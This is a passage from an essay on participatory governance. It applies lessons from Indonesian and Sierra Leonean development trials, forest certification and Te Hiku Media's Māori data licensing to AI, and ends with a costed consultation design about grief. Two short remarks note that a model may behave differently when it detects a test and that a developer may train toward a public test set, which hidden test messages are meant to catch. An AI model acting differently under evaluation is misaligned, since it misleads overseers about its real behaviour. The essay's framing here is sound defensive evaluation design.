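The vote had more effect on the women's projects. It made them more likely to be in poorer hamlets, which suggests that poor women had gained influence. But it also moved the kinds of project chosen closer to what village leaders wanted, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Olken suggests that leaders had more control over the nominations in poorer hamlets. If so, a poor woman who had gained a vote but no more say over the nominations might have voted for a road she didn't particularly want because the alternative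 was a well two kilometres away.

People's opinions of the process changed much more than the projects did. In villages that voted, the share of people who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher. Overall satisfaction with the programme was 13 points higher, and the share who said they would contribute labour, money or food was 17 points higher. These differences remained when Olken compared people whose villages had chosen similar projects in similar places. Only women voted on the women's projects, and for those projects only women's satisfaction clearly rose. Approval of the village head and the president didn't change, so the vote had not simply improved people's opinion of government in general.

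Democratic theorists could welcome this, since people accept a decision more readily when they have had a fair chance to influence it. But it also helps anyone who wants approval without making concessions. A company that had already settled the list of options could hold a vote, get much the same decision as before and have happier participants. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that participation has changed a decision.

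Voting may have led to bargaining even where it didn't change the project. One village head had planned to use his influence at the meeting to get a project for Hamlet Five, whose support he needed in the next election. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded people in Hamlet Four to support Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. He still got the project he wanted, but because of the vote he had to offer something in return.

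### Village committees in Sierra Leone

While Olken changed a single decision, a larger trial in Sierra Leone tested whether years of practice with participation would change how villages govern themselves. The programme, called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), began in 2005, three years after the end of a civil war that scholars partly blame on domination by chiefs and other elites. A computerised lottery selected 118 villages to take part and 118 for comparison, according to the International Growth Centre (2011). Each participating village got a grant of $4,667, or about $100 per household, and women and young people took positions such as treasurer.

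Facilitators visited regularly and trained a committee in each village to choose and manage projects democratically. In the programme's most intensive years, their help added up to about six months per village. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011) measured the results in 2009 and, in *Reshaping Institutions*, divided them into "hardware", such as buildings and trade, and "software", such as cooperation, trust and who takes part in decisions.

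The share of participating villages with a working community centre rose by 24 percentage points, and the share with a latrine rose by 21 points. These villages also had more traders and more goods for sale. By the end, 86% of them had a development committee, compared with 46% of the other villages.

To test whether GoBifo had changed how villagers worked together and made decisions, the researchers watched what they did after the programme ended. They gave each village six vouchers for building materials, each worth about $17 if the village added $33 of its own. GoBifo villages were no better at raising the money than the comparison villages. The researchers also offered every village a choice between a carton of batteries and some bags of salt, then left the villagers to decide and recorded who spoke. Women in GoBifo villages were no more likely to voice an opinion than women elsewhere.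 Male elders and chiefs had as much control over the new committees as their counterparts in the comparison villages had over similar bodies.

Casey and colleagues wrote down what they would count as success before they looked at the data, which mattered because they measured 318 outcomes. At a common threshold for statistical significance, about 16 of these would look significant by chance even if the programme had done nothing. They showed that, without the plan, they could have picked results to support two opposite conclusions about the programme's effect on institutions, both of them wrong. An organisation that reports a few encouraging results from a long list may be picking results in this way without meaning to.

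Some critics thought four years was too short for institutions to change. Others reanalysed the data with more sensitive methods and found some positive effects. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) reports on a follow-up of all 236 villages in 2016, eleven years after the programme began. The gain in hardware was 0.204 standard deviations, still about two thirds of its earlier size. The gain in software was 0.059, which was statistically significant but small. On a typical measure, the hardware effect would lift an average village above 58% of the comparison villages, and the software effect would lift it above 52%.

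The programme hadn't fully ended by then, either. After 2010, about half of the participating villages got another $1,300, and the staff stayed on the government payroll until at least 2016, although Casey and colleagues think the staff gave villages little help after 2012. So the results can't show what would have happened if the donors had simply left. Casey and colleagues also found what they call suggestive evidence that GoBifo villages took slightly more action during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, for example by making local rules.

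Before publishing these results, the researchers asked 126 experts to predict them. Policymakers in Sierra Leone were consistently more optimistic than academics, and they overestimated what the programme had achieved despite knowing the country well.

Trials in other countries have also found more change in buildings than in institutions. Liberia is a partial exception. A trial in 83 communities there found that a similar programme made people more willing to contribute money in an experimental game, but hardly improved their material welfare. As in Sierra Leone, people didn't become more likely to attend or speak up at ordinary community meetings.

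### When local elites take over

Donors give villages control over projects partly because outsiders don't know what villagers need. But the people who know a village best are often those who already run it. They can use a participatory process to get most of its benefits for themselves, which is called elite capture.

Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed nearly 500 studies of local participation for the World Bank in *Localizing Development* (2013). They found that participants tend to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours, and are more often men. Local elites captured more of the benefits in places that were remote or unequal or had low literacy. When a donor or government organised the participation, people often joined for the project's money, and limited evidence suggested that their cooperation usually faded when the project ended.

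But control by elites doesn't always harm everyone else. In Sierra Leone, the elders kept their authority, but most villages shared the benefits fairly and little money went missing. In an earlier study of five Jamaican communities, Rao and Ana María Ibáñez found that a small group of motivated people dominated the decisions. Only two communities got a project that most residents had wanted at the start, yet by the end over 80% of people said they were satisfied. The leaders may have chosen well, or people may have been grateful for any new school or road. As in Indonesia, the satisfaction figures don't show which explanation is right.

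Casey and colleagues describe another of Olken's experiments, on roads built under the same Indonesian programme. Guaranteed government audits reduced corruption more than encouraging villagers to attend meetings where project officials had to account for their spending. Villagers may notice that a road is too thin, but an auditor can examine the accounts and has less to fear from the village head. Mansuri and Rao likewise concluded that local participation works best when a responsive government supports it from above.

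### Where the comparisons and the trials disagree

In both the comparisons and the field trials, setting up a participatory body was much easier than changing who had power. Many Johannesburg partnerships existed mainly as entries in a register. GoBifo created working committees in nearly all of its villages, but the same elders remained in control. The elders in Sierra Leone, the World Bank and the companies that certify their forests through FSC all kept control of something the participatory process didn't cover.

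The two studies had different results when participants did get power. In the 305 environmental cases, participants' influence over the decision was the most stable predictor of a strong result. In Indonesia, giving voters the full final choice left the general projects almost unchanged. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. Newig's team asked whether a decision protected the environment, which many officials and developers would rather not do, so an environmental group with real power could change the result. Olken asked whether villages chose different projects, and most village men and their leaders already wanted roads, so giving voters the choice could make little difference.

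Control over the options may explain the rest. Olken's voters chose from a list that came out of the old process, while participants in some environmental cases could presumably help write the plan itself. The Indonesian result shows that delegating the last step may change little, but not that delegating power is useless. A trial could test this directly by giving some villages control over the nominations and others only the final vote.

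Research on the energy partnerships suggests that full-time staff make a partnership more effective, but GoBifo had paid staff for over a decade and still had only a tiny effect on village institutions. Both findings could be right, because staff can keep a programme running and still not teach anyone else to manage without it. A partnership that mainly needs to keep meeting should therefore pay for a secretariat. The Sierra Leonean results are less encouraging for a partnership that hopes its members will carry on by themselves.

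How far to trust each result depends partly on whether researchers observed it or asked about it.

| Finding | What the researchers relied on |
|---|---|
| Most Johannesburg partnerships did little of what they promised | Measurable outputs and stated goals |
| Participants' power goes with stronger environmental plans | Scores that readers gave to published case studies |
| Voting made Indonesian villagers more satisfied | Villagers' own answers |
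| Voting made them more willing to help with construction | What villagers said they intended to do |
| Women in GoBifo villages spoke no more than others in 2009 | Observers who recorded a real meeting |
| GoBifo's buildings lasted until 2016 | Physical inspection |
| Village institutions improved slightly by 2016 | Largely group interviews with local leaders |

The most encouraging results about participation itself come from self-reports, and researchers who observed people's behaviour found less change. Asking villagers is the only way to learn whether they feel fairly treated. But their promises to help with construction were predictions about behaviour, and Olken's study ended before any building began. Only about a quarter of the proposed projects later got funding, so most of the villagers who promised to help never had the chance to do so.

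## Which lessons from environmental and development programmes hold for AI

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in Scandinavia and companies in the United States both invited workers to help design new technology. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Scandinavian researchers wanted workers to have more control over their jobs and helped trade unions negotiate with employers. The American companies wanted better office products at lower cost, and the workers who helped them didn't necessarily benefit. Design workshops in Oslo and California might have looked much the same, but a Norwegian union could bargain over a result it disliked, while an American typist had to rely on the designers to listen.

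Procedures from environmental and development programmes will help with AI only if the conditions that made them work are also present there. Experience with those programmes suggests that a developer should give affected groups votes, pay for their participation, bring them in before the agenda is fixed, publish how their input was used, have outsiders verify compliance, and plan for when the initial funding runs out.

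### Votes need leverage

Timber companies in the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) accept that environmental groups and trade unions can block a change to the rules, because the companies want the FSC label, which would be worth less if the environmental groups left. ISEAL's *The evolving role of sustainability systems* traces the label to campaigns and consumer concern about illegal and destructive logging. FSC offered a standard and a way of tracing timber, so a shop could tell customers where the wood in its products came from.

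An AI developer can sell its model without any community's approval, and buyers rarely ask for it. Some authors want to change that through certification. *AI Certification* (2021) presents certificates as a way to tell outsiders what they can't see for themselves. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) proposes a voluntary certificate for public-interest AI that would cover a provider's commitment to human rights, its governance, its working conditions and its environmental record. *Informing Emerging AI Certification Programs Through Three Case Studies* draws guidance from environmental, food and banking programmes, on the grounds that AI develops faster than legislation.

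A certificate is useful to buyers who already care about what it certifies, but a man who turns to an AI assistant after his father's death will probably open whichever one is on his phone. The LessWrong post *Thoughts about policy ecosystems* gives a more hopeful example, saying that companies that follow the Global Reporting Initiative's standards for social responsibility reports make more meaningful improvements. But companies that volunteer to report may be the ones that already intended to improve.

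Large customers have more leverage. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) describes an agreement between Microsoft and Te Tumu Paeroa, the office of New Zealand's Māori trustee. Te Tumu Paeroa became the anchor tenant of Microsoft's data centres in New Zealand, and the agreement ensured that Māori data would stay in the country under a Māori framework. A Catholic hospital group could likewise refuse to buy an assistant unless the group could set the rules for conversations with dying patients. The group would then control what the assistant tells its patients, which is reasonable.

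Votes on a general-purpose model are harder to justify. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a foundation model (a large model that other products build on) if its developer intends it for every purpose. They propose that communities take part closer to particular uses, and they work through examples from clinical care, financial services and journalism.

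The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has members in many countries, so worldwide reach alone doesn't rule out votes. But FSC's members can adapt a general rule to each country's forests, whereas an AI developer's default reply to a mourner goes to Catholics and atheists alike. Villagers in a development programme can also see whether a road got built and complain to the village head. Users of an AI assistant see only their own conversations, and most will never meet anyone else the same rule affects.

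Suresh and colleagues' argument is a strong objection to communities governing the whole model, but a weaker one to their giving narrow advice. For example, Jewish advisers can correct a model's answers about the seven days of mourning without deciding how it should respond to everybody.

Birhane and colleagues give another reason to be careful about granting formal power. In the 1920s, British administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which made colonial rule look like participation while the chiefs enforced British orders. A developer that gave bishops votes on a rule for its AI could similarly tell parishioners that the rule was their own.

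### Paying people, and going on paying them

Paying participants works in village programmes because it allows people who can't afford to lose a day's wages to attend. Some of the people an AI developer needs to hear from are in the same position. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites an argument that participation can grow only if investment in infrastructure is comparable to what companies spent on scaling up AI.

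Paid participants may come for the money, and they may hesitate to criticise whoever provides it. An independent host can reduce this hesitation by holding the money and paying participants the same whatever they say.

The lesson about start-up money applies more strongly to AI than to villages. The villages in Sierra Leone at least kept many of their new buildings, but a consultation leaves nothing as durable. Developers replace their models within months, and a new model may lose a behaviour that the old one had learned. Someone therefore has to check every version for as long as the developer keeps releasing models.

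A developer can usually afford this but may stop wanting to, as Twitter did after its sale. Paying several years' costs in advance protects against this. As another safeguard, Mushkani suggests that cities include clauses on updates, renewed approval and expiry in contracts for AI systems. With such a clause, a rule about mourners would lapse unless somebody reviewed it.

### Asking early and answering in writing

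Whoever draws up the options for an AI consultation has the same advantage as the people who nominated projects in the Indonesian villages. It therefore makes sense to consult communities early. Developers replace models quickly, so advice that comes too late for one model may still be early for the next.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) observes that teams sometimes invite participation on one element of a system, such as how to measure its performance. But nobody has clearly shown how to extend those methods to collecting data for a large pretrained model or deciding its purpose. Early involvement matters less when everyone shares the goal. For example, the World Health Organization had already decided to stop Ebola when it consulted clergy about burials, and their advice still changed the burial rules.

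Publishing how a developer used people's input lets those people see whether their effort achieved anything. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue". Such consultations plainly occur in AI, and some developers publish their specifications, which makes it easier to show how they used the input. But publication has more effect where readers can go to court, as they could in Oakland, than where they can only complain.

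### Inspecting a forest and inspecting a model

Independent verification works when inspectors can see what they are checking and don't fear the person in charge. A forest inspector can count stumps, but an outsider can't see whether an AI developer used a community's examples repeatedly in training or not at all.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes using outside auditors to get around this. Secrecy protects a system but prevents scrutiny, and full disclosure risks giving away the company's technology. An auditor could examine the records in confidence and publish only a conclusion. That would help, provided the developer didn't choose and pay its own auditor, the way forest companies do.

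A model's replies are in some ways easier to inspect than a forest, because a tester in Nairobi can send two hundred messages to each new version and compare the answers without travelling. The results apply only to the version and settings tested, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Even so, a community that wants to know how an assistant treats mourners learns more from its replies than from its training records.

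The table gives a verdict on whether each lesson holds for AI. None of the verdicts is based on a trial with an AI developer, so each confidence rating is a judgement about whether the cause behind the original lesson is also present in AI.

| Lesson | Why it works elsewhere | Whether the cause exists in AI | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give affected groups votes | Companies need something the groups can withhold | Rarely, because developers can sell models without their approval | Fails for a general model, holds for a community's own product or data | Moderate |
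| Fund participation | Unpaid meetings exclude people with little time or money | Yes | Holds | High |
| Involve groups before the agenda is fixed | The choice of options shapes the result | Yes for each new model, seldom for the decision to build it | Holds for narrow questions | Moderate |
| Publish how input was used | People can see what happened and object | Yes, though few can force a response | Holds | Moderate |
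| Verify compliance independently | The inspector can see the result and has less to fear | Yes for replies, no for training | Holds for behaviour | High |
| Plan for the end of start-up money | Founders and funders leave | Yes, and every new model needs checking | Holds | High |

### Te Hiku Media

After its review of standard-setting initiatives, MSI Integrity began promoting businesses that workers and communities govern and own. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand whose community had something technology companies wanted, shows what community ownership can achieve in AI.

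Five tribes own Te Hiku, a station that dates from 1990. According to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), the proportion of Māori who spoke their language had fallen from 90% to 12% within a generation, after decades in which schools shamed and beat children for using it. Te Hiku had recordings of elders whose speech showed little influence from English. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wanted to put them online, and the local tribes agreed. He and his partner, the engineer Keoni Mahelona, didn't want to give Facebook or YouTube rights over the recordings, so they built their own platform.

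They then used recordings to train speech recognition software. The archive has about 1,000 hours of speech, and contributors consent to its use and keep ownership, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites Time magazine's report that the software was 92% accurate and outperformed attempts by large technology companies. That figure doesn't show how accurate the software is for each dialect or with background noise.

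Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the data and calls its terms a *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, licence. Anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's language tools must sign a legally binding agreement not to use them for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori language, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about themselves (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Te Hiku has also turned down companies that offered to buy its recordings, according to *IKTRACE* (2026).

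Te Hiku accepts conditions on other people's recordings too. In 2024 RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, announced terms for Te Hiku's access to its archive material (RNZ, 2024). Te Hiku may not profit from that access or reuse the recordings in ways the parties haven't agreed to, and a review will check whether its tools handle dialects and old names better. The review matters because it makes testing the software a condition of access to the data. A religious archive could similarly require a developer to show that its model had learned to recognise two hundred regional saints.

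The licence binds only people who sign it. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Business Day's *Indigenous groups in New Zealand and US take issue with some AI* (2023) reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than Te Hiku's whole archive. Mahelona, Leoni and two colleagues objected to what OpenAI had done in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023).

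A community has more leverage when a developer needs its data. A good Māori speech recogniser needs Māori data, but OpenAI could have released Whisper without its Māori audio, which made up only 0.2% of the total. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reports that Jones told a conference in 2025, "There is no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data." That is true of such a recogniser but not of AI in general.

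Getting data back after training is also difficult. Deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence on a finished model, and the surest remedy is to train the model again. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without the Māori recordings. Someone replied that the page was for an English-only version and that the multilingual one was elsewhere.

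New Zealand is also unusually favourable to such efforts. Kukutai says that Māori are about 17% of the population, that tribes have considerable economic and political power, and that the law recognises the language as a treasure belonging to Māori. Te Hiku's language project won public research funding in 2019. Even there, the law doesn't recognise collective privacy rights, and Kukutai thinks communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse.

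Other Māori organisations are trying to make this control last. A trust set up for tribal leaders now sells secure data storage to tribes and other groups, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026). Customers' fees could keep the service going without a grant. At the University of Waikato, by contrast, an unsolicited award from Google helped researchers build a synthetic voice in a regional dialect, which other tribes can use as a template. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) describes the award as unrestricted. The team could therefore decide what to build, but Google has no obligation to pay for another voice.

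A newer specification turns Māori principles into 80 mandatory requirements for developers. It divides data into three classes, according to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026). AI systems may use the first class freely and the second only after consultation with the data's guardians. The third must stay offline. A community may also withdraw its data if the system proves racist or biased, though the case of Whisper shows that withdrawal may achieve little once training is over. The specification is still at an early stage.

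Religious communities have less to withhold than Te Hiku did. Scriptures, sermons and commentaries are already on the web, so a model can discuss Catholicism without the Church's help. Developers mostly lack unpublished knowledge, such as a chaplain's knowledge of which sentences comfort people and which make them leave the room. Chaplains often owe the bereaved confidentiality, so they can't simply license their notes, but they could write new examples from experience and set conditions on how a developer uses them.

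### Communities that align their own models

Communities could also shape a model's behaviour themselves instead of advising a company. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Oriane Peter and Kate Devlin build on a proposal for communities to train small additions to a shared model. The technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's original numbers alone and adds a correction to some of its large tables:

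W′ = W + BA

W is one of the original tables, and B and A are two thinner tables whose product has the same size as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. A community could therefore train and store its own addition for far less than it would cost to change the whole model.

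Peter and Devlin imagine a video game whose characters belong to real communities. Each community trains its own addition, licenses it to the game company and can withdraw it if a storyline is insulting. A dissenting group can train a separate version, so nobody has to settle who speaks for the whole community. But for a chatbot that informs voters, they want some central oversight, because a separate model for each party could reinforce its supporters' opinions.

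By that reasoning, a diocese could sensibly own the assistant it offers to parishioners. A general assistant is more like the voters' chatbot. Peter and Devlin's proposal would help the mourner only after he had said whose perspective he wanted.

There are practical obstacles as well. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) points out that such training needs a model's weights, the numbers in those tables, and that many popular language models don't have published weights. Not every community has the money or skills, and a small addition might reduce a tradition to its clichés. Some communities may want to train models to demean others, so whoever runs the product would still need to set limits. A licence can be hard to enforce against a company that has kept a copy, so a community that wants to be able to withdraw its addition would do better to run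 the model on its own computers, as Te Hiku does with its tools. Peter and Devlin say their proposals still need testing.

### A consultation about grief

The lessons that hold are enough for a consultation on the single question of how a general assistant should answer bereaved people who haven't said what they believe. In the design below, participants do not vote on the model. The consultation lasts two years, on the assumption that there will be four new models in that time.

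1. The developer pays the whole cost in advance to an independent host, such as a university. It publishes a list of what the consultation can change, including specification wording, training examples, tests and product rules.
2. The host recruits 24 people: 12 through institutions, eight for their viewpoints and four from groups that institutions tend to leave out. It pays everyone the same daily fee.
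3. Participants describe difficult conversations they have had with mourners and choose which problems to work on. The developer's staff explain how training works but don't present a draft.
4. Participants write 200 test messages and a marking guide. The developer gets 100 of the messages, and the host keeps the other 100 under a licence that forbids training on them. The host adds 100 messages about job loss and divorce for comparison.
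5. The host tests the current model. Participants then make suggestions, and within 60 days the developer says in writing what it did with each one and why. The speakers check the wording of their suggestions before the host publishes the list.
6. The host repeats the test on each new model and publishes the results. If replies improve on the developer's 100 messages but not on the hidden ones, the developer has probably trained its model for the test.

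The costs are rough assumptions in US dollars.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half-time coordinator | Two years at $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Recruitment and interpreters | Fixed sum | $70,000 |
| Participants' fees | 24 people × 8 days × $500 | $96,000 |
| Marking replies | 5 rounds × 180 hours × $50 | $45,000 |
| Test engineer | 5 rounds × 10 days × $800 | $40,000 |
| Developer's written answers | 400 hours × $150 | $60,000 |
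| Later testing | 6 rounds × $17,000 | $102,000 |
| **Total** | | **$533,000** |

The marking figure assumes four replies to each of the 300 messages, with three people spending three minutes on each reply. Meetings take place online. The last item pays for two tests a year for three years after the meetings end, when the developer's interest is most likely to have faded.

The host should stop the consultation in any of three cases. If the current model fails fewer than 20 of the hidden messages, it already handles grief fairly well, and the money would do more good on another question. If the developer misses the 60-day deadline, the host should publish the unanswered suggestions and end the meetings. The host should also end them after the second new model unless failures on the hidden messages have fallen by at least 15 percentage points, and by more than failures on the comparison messages.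 With 100 messages, a fall of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

In the last two cases, the host keeps the unspent money for further testing. Otherwise a developer that no longer wanted to take part in the consultation could get a refund by not answering letters about it.
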